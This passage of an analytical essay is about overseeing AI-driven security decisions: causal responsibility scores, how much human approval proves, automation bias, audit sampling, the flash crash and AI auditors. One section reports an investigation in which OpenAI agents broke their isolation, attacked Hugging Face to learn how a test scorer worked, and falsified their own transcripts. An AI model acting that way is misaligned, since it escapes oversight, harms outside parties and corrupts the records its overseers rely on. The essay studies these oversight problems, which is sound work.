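Even with a perfect record, the committee may be unable to tell which assessor caused a wrong decision. Courts commonly use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. In the specimen record, assessors A and B voted yes and C voted no. Two yes votes were enough to take the site offline, so it would have stayed online if either A or B had voted no, and the test counts both as causes. Suppose instead that C had also voted yes. The site would then have gone offline even if one of the three had voted no, so the test finds that none of them caused it. The definition of a decisive error has the same problem when agents vote in parallel instead of taking turns.

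*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a forest fire with this structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. It sets out a test, which goes back to work by Halpern and Pearl, of whether the outcome would depend on the act if some other facts had been different. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Further conditions exclude acts that played no part, such as throwing a stone that reaches a bottle just after another stone has broken it.

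Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

In the unanimous version of the data-centre case, if one of the other two assessors had voted no, the vote would have been two to one and assessor A's answer would have decided the matter. That takes one change, so k is 1 and A scores 1/2, as do B and C. The official could have kept the site online by refusing, whatever the assessors had said, so k is 0 and the official scores 1.

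These scores are not shares of blame, since here they add up to 2.5 even without the other services. The operating service, which only carried out a signed order, also scores 1. In the actual record, C dissented, so A and B score 1 each and C scores 0. Assessors who voted yes therefore score lower when more of them make the same mistake. With five assessors and a required majority of three, a unanimous vote would give each assessor a score of 1/3, but the official would still score 1.

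Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for these scores, and they note that the law often assigns responsibility differently. Under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and the victim may be able to recover the whole sum from either. A committee could use the scores to find the points where a different answer would have stopped the shutdown, but it should not use them to divide a fine.

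Their separate measure of blame also accounts for what each party knew. A party's blame is its expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has blame 1/10.

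The outcome at issue for the official is that a harmless site went offline. Suppose the official had accepted assessor A's 85% and so believed there was a 15% chance that the site was harmless. Approving the shutdown has responsibility 1 for the outcome if the site was harmless, and 0 if it was hostile, because then the outcome doesn't occur. The official's blame is therefore 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0, or 0.15. But a careful official might have noticed that both yes votes drew on the same intercept, and put the chance at 50%. Measured against what the official should have known, the blame would then be 0.5. Chockler and Halpern give the similar case of a doctor who was unaware of a drug's well-documented side effects, and they leave it to lawyers to argue over which state of knowledge counts. The committee would have to argue over the same question, and it could hardly begin without a record of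 what information the official had.

All these scores depend on which facts the investigator treats as possible causes. Suppose the unanimous case also includes the shared intercept, and A and B would both have voted no without it. Changing the intercept alone would then keep the site online, so it scores 1, while each assessor still scores 1/2. An investigator who considered only the services would miss the intercept's role.

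The rule that two votes are enough is even easier to overlook. C dissented, so a rule requiring unanimity would have kept the site online. But the rule isn't a step in the trace, because somebody chose it when designing the chain, possibly years earlier. An investigator who treats it as background can't name it as a cause, just as most accounts of a forest fire don't mention oxygen. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and its formal method does not settle which model is right. A ministry that decides what the trace contains therefore also partly decides whom an investigator can blame.

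### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An investigation from the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how this works outside a benchmark. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test communicated without permission, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research did the work.

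The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed off after the incident. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

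The investigators reconstructed the attack in detail. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they identified the agent that set up the main communication channel and established the order of events. They attributed about 95% of the participating agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also found that the test itself contributed to the attack, because many of its tasks were impossible as set, which encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat.

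METR reports that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. That is plenty for describing how hundreds of agents behaved, but the missing part could include the record of who gave one particular order. More than 7% of the transcripts included entries that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, and it saw no evidence of larger ones, though it couldn't rule them out. The calculation with ten links treats errors in the record as accidents, which is too optimistic when the systems under investigation can write to their own record.

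METR used AI agents for much of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and three people could not have read them in six days. The agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They sometimes missed data, invented differences between datasets, or described deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It checked what it could, but had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR says it might not have noticed if the agents had lied. In Zheng's tests, the same model found the failing step in only a quarter of the long traces, which averaged 29 steps.

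METR came by invitation and could not demand anything, so it was not an outside overseer in the strict sense. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

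The two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, including one that OpenAI requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the way the behaviour had arisen in training were out of scope. The investigators could therefore name the test as a cause but could not assess the safeguards. Similarly, an investigator who had only the ministry's trace could blame an assessor but not the person who decided that two votes were enough.

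## Does a human approval show that a human decided?

The committee will probably start with the official's signature, because it is the only entry in the specimen record that ties the shutdown to a person. But signing takes a second, and how much the signature proves depends on what the official did before signing.

### At the approval point

The official begins by opening a file, which in the specimen record held the three lawful options and the assessors' findings, but not the discarded or unlawful options or the assessors' inputs. Unless B's finding mentioned intercept 17, the official could not have known that both yes votes relied on it.

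The committee can't tell whether the official spent an hour on the file or ten seconds, because the record shows that the site went offline at 04:12 but not when the official opened the file or signed the order.

The official is easier to blame for a wrong refusal than for a wrong approval. If the official refuses and the data centre then launches an attack, the official has personally overruled two assessors, whereas an official who wrongly approves can point to the assessors, the legal opinion and the normal procedure. Refusing can also mean more paperwork. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), discusses rules that make staff give written reasons, or get a supervisor's approval, before they override an algorithm. Such rules may prevent careless refusals, but they also make it easier to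 agree.

Finally, the system logs the answer. The specimen record shows the official's choice but gives no reasons for it.

A signature like this might prove that the official was present, understood the proposal, or would have refused a bad one. Presence is the easiest to establish, though a login shows only that somebody used the official's credentials. Understanding is harder to establish and isn't enough, because an official who understands every proposal may still approve them all to avoid trouble. If the official would have approved a bad proposal too, the review was nominal, but the record of this approval can't show what the official would have done with a different proposal.

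### What an approval is worth

An overseer can still ask how much an approval tells them on average. Let q be the share of proposals reaching the official that are sound, d the chance that the official refuses a bad proposal, and r the chance that the official refuses a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved proposal is sound is

P(sound | approved) = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − d)].

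Suppose nine in ten of the services' proposals are sound, so q is 0.9. If an official refuses nothing, d and r are both 0 and the result is 0.90, the same figure the committee would have assumed without human review. If another official refuses 90% of bad proposals and 5% of sound ones, the result is about 0.99. Out of 1,000 proposals, the first official approves all 100 bad ones and the second approves 10.

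Refusing often doesn't help by itself. An official who tossed a coin would refuse half of all proposals, but d and r would be equal and the result would still be 0.90.

The committee also cannot work out d from an official's approval rate. The careful official in the example approves 86.5% of proposals. Somebody who refused 13.5% of proposals at random would have the same approval rate, but their approvals would be worthless as evidence. To estimate d, somebody has to find out what happens to proposals known to be bad.

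Because d describes the whole approval point, including the file and the time allowed, a low d doesn't necessarily mean the official is lazy. If intercept 17 was a good forgery and the file didn't mention it, even a very conscientious official would probably have approved the shutdown.

### How often people refuse bad advice

Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. People with this bias may accept a system's output even when other information contradicts it.

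Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country experiment, described in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

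When the AI gave wrong advice about an easy image, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. If officials approved bad proposals at those rates, d would be about 0.92 at the cadets' rate and 0.82 at the civilians' rate.

An official at an approval point would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the official sees the assessors' findings first. The figures also count only people who changed their answer, so they leave out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. And since about half of the advice was wrong, participants had little chance to get used to trusting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors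 with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the formula, raising q may therefore lower d.

The experiment also can't give a value for r. In both groups, participants "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

The cadets' training, which covers working with AI, might explain the difference between them and the civilians, but the experiment can't establish that. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice images right, against 52% for the civilians, who would have got about 50% by guessing. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the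 average military right now".

People do far worse when they approve one routine request after another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are presumably safe, but Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measures d directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

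Only 143 testers refused it, so d was 0.136. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

If r is about 0.03, roughly the share of real requests that users reject, approval by one of these testers would raise the committee's confidence from 0.90 to 0.91. After 50 requests, a tester's approval would raise it by only about 0.002. Approval by someone with the cadets' d and the same r would raise it from 0.90 to 0.99.

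Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers may also have been careless because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, although they knew somebody was evaluating them. The result is still a warning for a ministry whose services are nearly always right, because its officials, like the testers, would see many sound proposals for each bad one.

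The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some of the rejected plans may be safe but do the wrong job, so the figure doesn't measure what share of unsafe plans users catch. It does suggest that people engage more with a few substantial choices than with a long series of small ones. An official choosing between three responses to a suspected attack is in a better position than one who has to authorise every command the operating service sends.

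Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. A ministry might reasonably decide to replace the official with a seventh service. That could reduce bad decisions, but the committee would then have nobody to question at that point in the chain.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known dispute about human approval in a security decision concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups, to label them as military targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of it based on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary of their claims in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the list at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and officers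 knew that the system was only about 90% accurate in identifying militants. One source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), describes human staff as often only a "rubber stamp" and reports spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male.

The army rejected this account, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives and calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to UPI (2024), a spokesman said that analysts must conduct an independent analysis and that both an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. The army also says its procedures do not permit strikes on whole categories of people without an individual assessment of each strike.

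In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. He suggests that the army was describing how its process should work, while the officers were describing how it did work in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, and guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. If each target had gone to one lawyer, the lawyer would have had about 17 minutes to review it, which Elliott considers too little for diligent review. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied in a comment on the article that not every target requires a lawyer's review, and criticised Elliott for relying on anonymous sources.

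Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, and attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they are right.

If the officers' account is right, the formula shows that their approval added little assurance. This example sets q at 0.9 and uses "sound" to mean only that the person belonged to an armed group. A strike on a member could still be unlawful, for instance because of the civilians nearby. Checking that a target is male would exclude women whom the system had listed by mistake, but not men. For men, both d and r would be close to 0, so the figure would stay at 0.90 after approval. On a list of 37,000 people, a figure of 0.90 means about 3,700 mistakes.

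Under the army's account, d could be much higher. But the approval log might look the same in both cases, with an intelligence officer's name and a commander's name beside each target. An overseer would need to know when each person opened the file, what they read, and how often they refused.

### The moral crumple zone

An uninformative signature can still determine who gets the blame. In a 2019 paper that Green cites, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

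One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but she argues that focusing on those mistakes can hide how automation had shaped the pilots' job and left them with the hardest part of it.

The official in the data-centre case is in a similar position. The official scored 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. The record includes the official's name but perhaps not those of the people who decided what the file would contain. The committee could dismiss the official and feel it had found the culprit, but the next official would receive the same kind of file.

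Green finds this problem in human oversight policies more generally. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

That doesn't excuse every official. Someone who accepts the authority to approve an attack can reasonably be expected to protest if the file is inadequate or the time too short. Having to answer for mistakes may make officials read more carefully, but it may also make them approve more readily if refusing is the choice that could end their careers. A fair inquiry would question whoever designed the approval step as well as the official responsible for the approval.

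Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review both. For the ministry, this would mean measuring d before the first real decision instead of leaving the committee to guess it afterwards.

### Making approvals more informative

The most direct way to measure d is to give officials test proposals known to be bad. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The ministry could copy a precaution from Anthropic's experiment, in which the vendor changed only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command could not run even if a tester approved it.

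This takes many tests. An official who catches 90% of bad proposals would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a committee that wants 95% confidence that d is above 0.9 needs at least 29 tests without a miss. For decisions as rare as disabling a foreign data centre, tests would greatly outnumber real cases. The ministry would have to run exercises, or pool the results of several officials and accept a figure for the approval point as a whole, not for each official. The tests also have to resemble the mistakes that the services make. An official might catch 29 absurd proposals and still miss one based on a forged intercept. Because each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, the experiment doesn't show whether regular testing would keep people alert.

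Recorded reasons could show whether the official understood the proposal. A reason like "Satisfied with the evidence" proves almost nothing, but a note asking why B had received a summary of intercept 17 would show that the official had studied the assessments. Green says that rules requiring staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override an algorithm still need evaluation. A ministry that requires reasons should require them for approvals too, so that refusing doesn't take more work than approving. An official could still ask a language model to write the reasons.

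A better-supported idea is for the official to reach a view before seeing the recommendation. Green reports that this can help, and the West Point experiment used this order. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an algorithm's output and verify it independently, and that some kinds of explanation can increase misplaced trust. In the data-centre case, the official could read the main evidence and record a judgement before the system revealed the three votes. The committee could then see whether the official changed their mind after seeing them, and in which direction.

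A minimum review time would rule out a 20-second approval, but the official could leave the file open without reading it. Time is also a poor measure of attention. The cadets had at most 10 seconds for their first look at an aircraft and still rejected most of the bad advice, because they knew which three features to check. Long reviews also take a lot of staff time. At an hour each, reviewing 37,000 names would occupy about 18 officers for a year.

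Publishing refusal rates takes less effort, and a rate of zero over thousands of proposals would be a reason to investigate. But a higher rate doesn't prove that officials refuse the right proposals, as the example of random refusals shows. In the Lavender dispute, according to Elliott, the Israeli academic Tal Mimran said that lawyers and commanders did sometimes reject targets the system proposed. To interpret that, an overseer would need to know how often they did so and whether the rejected targets were worse than the approved ones. Officials could also raise a published rate by refusing a few proposals that nobody cares about.

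A second approver can help a lot if both approvers are good and make their mistakes independently. With q at 0.9, if each official refuses 90% of bad proposals and 5% of sound ones, adding a second official would raise the result from about 0.99 to 0.999, but the two together would block nearly 10% of sound proposals. If both approvers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the result would be only about 0.92.

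It is also hard to make the two officials' decisions independent. The second official may check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature, and the first may do the same knowing that someone else will check. Hiding each official's answer until both have decided would reduce this problem, but not if both read a file that omits intercept 17. The second official would add more by starting from the assessors' inputs.

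## How much can outsiders check when decisions come at machine speed?

A second official starting from the assessors' inputs might need a day to reach a view, but some attacks would leave the ministry only seconds. Nobody can then read a file before the services act, so any human approval has to come earlier and cover many actions at once. This changes what a committee can check afterwards.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

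Drexler would leave split-second tactical choices to machines and keep strategy for humans. He argues that this need not slow the response to an attack, because a strategy that took years to develop can still call for immediate action. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which includes swift and overwhelming counterstrikes.

He expects that events will rarely call for an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed if leaders have planned with good advice. Defenders could have arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence, planning and equipment already in place. People could then deliberate at their own pace while machines dealt with the immediate threat.

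How much outsiders can check depends on whether the defenders prepared in time. If they didn't, a leader may have to make the "quick, gut choice" that Drexler allows for, and an oversight committee would learn little by asking for the reasons afterwards. A strategy that humans approve in advance is more promising for an audit, even if it allows "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances", as he suggests, because somebody had time to think about it and the committee can ask that person to defend it.

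Many small tactical actions can together have a strategic effect. Services that disconnect suspicious foreign sites one at a time might eventually cut off most of a neighbouring country's banks. No human would have chosen that outcome, and each disconnection might look reasonable on its own. A committee would therefore need to see running totals as well as individual cases.

### One rule, ten thousand actions

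Suppose the official signs a standing order in January that lets the operating service disconnect a site for up to an hour if at least two assessors report an attack in progress with 90% confidence or more. The order exempts sites that serve hospitals. The services use this power 10,000 times during the year.

The committee can start with the order, which is short and has a human author. It can ask why the author chose 90%, and why the order protects hospitals but not waterworks. Then it has to check whether the order allowed each of the 10,000 disconnections. The review happens afterwards, so it doesn't slow the services down.

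A simple program can check every logged confidence figure and disconnection time. But the log may be wrong about whether a site served a hospital, and finding out could take a day of phone calls. A disconnection can also comply with the order and still be a mistake, for example if two assessors reported 92% confidence but the site was running weather models. The committee has to decide whether to look for breaches of the order, mistakes, or both.

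Looser orders are easier to comply with. If the order had allowed "proportionate measures in extraordinary circumstances", almost any action would have complied, and the committee would have learned very little from a perfect compliance record. The flexibility that Drexler recommends may well be good for defence, but it weakens this kind of audit. If an AI service also decides when circumstances are extraordinary, it controls when the ordinary limits apply.

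### How many cases to read

A committee that can't read every case can read a random sample. If a share p of all decisions break the rule, the chance that n random cases include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the committee needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table assumes that a careful review takes four hours.

| Share of decisions that break the rule | Cases needed | Hours of work | Cases needed if reviewers miss half of the violations |
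|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,196 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,980 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 119,824 | 59,914 |

The last column uses p times the share of violations that reviewers catch, instead of p alone. Reviewers who catch half of the violations need about twice as many cases, and those who catch a tenth need about ten times as many.

If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, a committee with three staff could review 1,500 cases in a year, enough to detect a violation rate of about 0.2%. Detecting a rate of 0.1% would take six people a year.

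The number of cases the committee needs to sample hardly depends on the total number of decisions. For the 10,000 disconnections, the exact figures are slightly lower than in the table, at 294 cases for a violation rate of 1% and 2,588 for 0.1%. For ten million disconnections, they would almost match the table. So machine speed alone doesn't prevent an audit by sampling, provided that the committee only wants to know whether violations are common.

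Sampling is not enough when an audit is supposed to find every violation. If 0.1% of a million decisions break the rule, there are 1,000 violations, and a sample of 2,995 will typically contain three of them. The people affected by the other 997 get no remedy. If only one of the 10,000 disconnections was unlawful, the committee would have to read 9,500 files for a 95% chance of finding it. A disconnected hospital would presumably complain, which would reveal the violation, but people whom a service has wrongly put under surveillance may never know they have grounds to complain.

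Committees can find violations more efficiently by looking where they are likely. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 disconnections broke the order, and 80 of those were among the 500 cases in which an assessor dissented. A random sample of 18 of these 500 cases would have a better than 95% chance of including a violation. The committee should still read some unanimous cases, because otherwise the ministry will learn that they are never checked.

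This arithmetic doesn't apply if the ministry picks the sample. With 9,900 lawful disconnections to choose from, it could supply 299 flawless files without forging anything. Even honest officials might prefer cases with tidy paperwork. For example, the first transcripts OpenAI selected for the Hugging Face investigation left gaps that the investigators had to point out.

The committee also needs a complete list to draw from, and the ministry has to finalize that list before learning which cases the committee will read. If the list omits the 100 violations, no sample from it will include them, whatever its size. The committee can check the list against records the ministry doesn't control, such as internet providers' logs of outages. An outage that looks like a disconnection but isn't on the list would deserve more attention than anything in the sample.

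### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets already produce large numbers of automated decisions, which regulators try to reconstruct. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, the main US share indices were already down when they fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes. Almost 8,000 securities traded that day, according to CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official reconstruction by staff of the two federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. *The Flash Crash* counts 15,422 traders and 1,030,204 trades in a single futures contract that day, compared with about 446,000 trades a day over the previous three days. A person who spent one second on each of those 1,030,204 trades would need 286 hours to look at them all.

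The official account of the flash crash begins with a trading program that followed a rule set in advance. *What Caused the Flash Crash?* (Mother Jones, 2010) quotes the account's description of the program, which a large investor started at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The magazine identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

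Under this rule, the program sells faster when trading becomes frantic, even if the price is collapsing. An overseer who checked each sale against the rule might have found no violations, because the danger was in the rule itself, which ignored price. Reading the rule would have revealed this better than sampling the sales. The ministry's standing order could have a similar flaw, so the committee needs to review the order itself as well as look for breaches.

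The investigation took far longer than the crash. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Regulators had no single comprehensive record of trading at the time. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2012) that they had to assemble data from several sources and reconcile the differences. It said such data need to be accurate, complete, accessible and timely. A ministry's traces could be accurate and complete but not accessible if each of the six services stored them in a different format.

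### A record of every order

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders across US stock and options markets. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'* reported that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, said most of the data needed to reconstruct such an event would reach regulators in real time and the rest within days. The SEC first estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to create, assuming it would have to be built from scratch. The final rule of 2012 relaxed several technical requirements and let the exchanges consider building on their existing systems.

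Each exchange or broker that handles an order reports what it did and attaches an identifier. The database links these identifiers so a regulator can follow an order from origin to execution or cancellation. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), no other source gives regulators information on individual orders across markets. A committee would want similar records from the ministry's services.

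The exchanges reported that the system was fully implemented in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. By 2025 it had cost more than $500 million to build, according to Mondaq's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*. In 2016 the SEC had expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason is that the plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, whereas the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

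The volume of data alone is a poor reason for a security ministry not to keep a record. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events. Even if each of the 10,000 disconnections produced a thousand log entries, the ministry would have only ten million to store, though it would still have to pay for design, staff and security.

It is harder to establish how useful the audit trail has been. FINRA (2026), a body that regulates brokers, calls the trail's role essential, but a FINRA affiliate runs the system. The SEC also has a stake because it ordered the project, but its support is more persuasive. It reviewed the whole system in 2026, under pressure over costs and privacy, and still concluded that regulators need it. However, Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* reports that the SEC agreed to drop one online search tool because it was used too little to justify the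 expense. Other search tools remain.

The audit trail also covers only shares and listed options, not futures, so it would not contain the E-mini sales that begin the official account of the flash crash, the event that prompted the trail. Investigators could trace the consequences in the stock market more quickly than in 2010, but they would need another source for those sales. A committee could have the same problem if the law gave it traces from the ministry's services but not from an intelligence agency that supplied the intercepts.

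To save money, the SEC (2026) approved an amendment in March that lets the operators delete data older than three years and relaxes some processing deadlines. The largest saving, $23.5 million to $32 million a year, comes from storage. Three years may be enough for most trading cases, but a court might not review a disputed security decision until after that. The SEC has also let the exchanges remove customers' names from the database. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through an anonymous identifier, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is.

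In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system and fund it with money from Congress. Currently, 29 exchanges and other self-regulating bodies own it jointly, an arrangement that the SEC considered difficult to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The proposal is not final, and Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* had reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027. If the proposal is adopted, the SEC will hold the record itself instead of relying on a company that the exchanges own. The ministry's committee would need a legislature to give it comparable power.

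### Checking as ritual

Even a well-funded overseer may end up inspecting paperwork. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors who couldn't inspect so much work directly often inspected the organisations' own systems of control instead. An organisation could then satisfy them by having the right procedures and documents. Power thought such audits could reassure the public even if no one had shown that they improved the work, and that when audits failed, the usual response was to demand more audits.

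A committee facing 10,000 files might similarly settle for confirming that the ministry keeps traces, tests its assessors and has a signed order. A ministry could do all of that and still regularly disconnect harmless sites. Random sampling helps because somebody has to open real files, but a reviewer with hundreds of similar cases may start ticking boxes without examining each one closely, much as the Claude Code testers kept approving commands.

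The committee can test its reviewers as the ministry would test its officials, by secretly adding files with known violations to the cases they review. If the reviewers catch half of those violations, the committee should use the last column of the table. If nobody has measured what share of violations the reviewers miss, finding none in 299 cases doesn't justify much confidence that the true violation rate is below 1%.

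Overseers should still examine controls despite Power's criticism, but they should ask whether a control would work, not just whether it exists. The 2010 sell program's instruction to ignore price, for example, was a fault in a control, and a reader could have questioned it before the program sold anything.

### Auditors with AI of their own

If reading takes too long, overseers could use AI to do it. Drexler proposes using AI about as capable as the systems it supervises to criticise plans, monitor actions, and warn of problems or intervene. In his discussion of biomedical research, he also suggests that models of what people care about could direct scarce human attention to where it is needed. He doesn't say that a court or legislature would run these tools, but his proposal doesn't rule it out.

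Even a mediocre AI reviewer could save the committee a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 of a million decisions break the rule, and the AI reads all million. It flags 90% of the violations and 5% of the lawful decisions, which makes 50,850 flagged cases, including 900 violations. The committee could not read them all, but a random sample of 168 would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Reading that sample would take 672 hours, compared with 11,980 without the AI reviewer.

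The tool would also miss 100 violations among the 949,150 cases it didn't flag. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, human reviewers would need to check a random sample of about 28,400 unflagged cases, which would take more than 110,000 hours. So the committee could prove with little work that violations occur, but would need a great deal of work to learn what kinds of violation its tool misses.

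Evidence from 2026 suggests AI reviewers do some of this work much better than the rest. Anthropic's automated check far outperformed human testers, but the commands in that comparison were clearly dangerous. Language models still often fail to find the step where a complicated task went wrong. METR needed AI agents to cover the Hugging Face transcripts in time, but the agents' analysis contained errors.

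Those agents also ran on one of the models under investigation, and an auditor that shares a model with the system it audits may make the same mistakes. If assessors A and B accepted a forged intercept as genuine, an AI auditor with the same base model could well accept it too, and would then confirm that the ministry had followed its order.

Adding known violations to the files might not expose this weakness, because people can only plant the kinds of violation they think of. The tool might catch 90% of those. But if half of the real violations came from an error the tool shares with the assessors, and it caught none of that half and 90% of the rest, it would catch only 45% of real violations.

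Using a second tool from a different developer would help, and would let the committee estimate how many violations both tools had missed. Suppose human reviewers confirm 60 violations flagged by the first tool and 50 flagged by the second, with 40 flagged by both. The second tool found 40 of the first tool's 60, or two-thirds. If the tools err independently, it probably found about two-thirds of all violations, so its 50 imply a total of about 75. The tools found 70 different violations between them, so they missed about five. But if both tools accept forged intercepts, the estimate will leave out those cases, however many there are.

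Overseers also need enough computing power and technical staff to use such tools. Drexler's proposal calls for capabilities comparable to those of the systems under supervision, but his security plan gives defenders an overwhelming advantage in resources over attackers, and the ministry would have that advantage over the committee too. If the committee has to borrow its AI reviewer from the ministry, the ministry can choose the model, its instructions and the cases it reviews. A smaller model that the committee runs on its own computers might catch fewer violations, but the committee could test it, change it and keep the ministry from learning what it checks for.

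## What can outsiders see when the evidence is secret?

Even a committee with its own AI reviewer needs access to the files, and the ministry may withhold those on the data centre because they are secret. It may have good reason to do so. If intercept 17 became public, the foreign state could work out which of its channels somebody was listening to.

### The double black box

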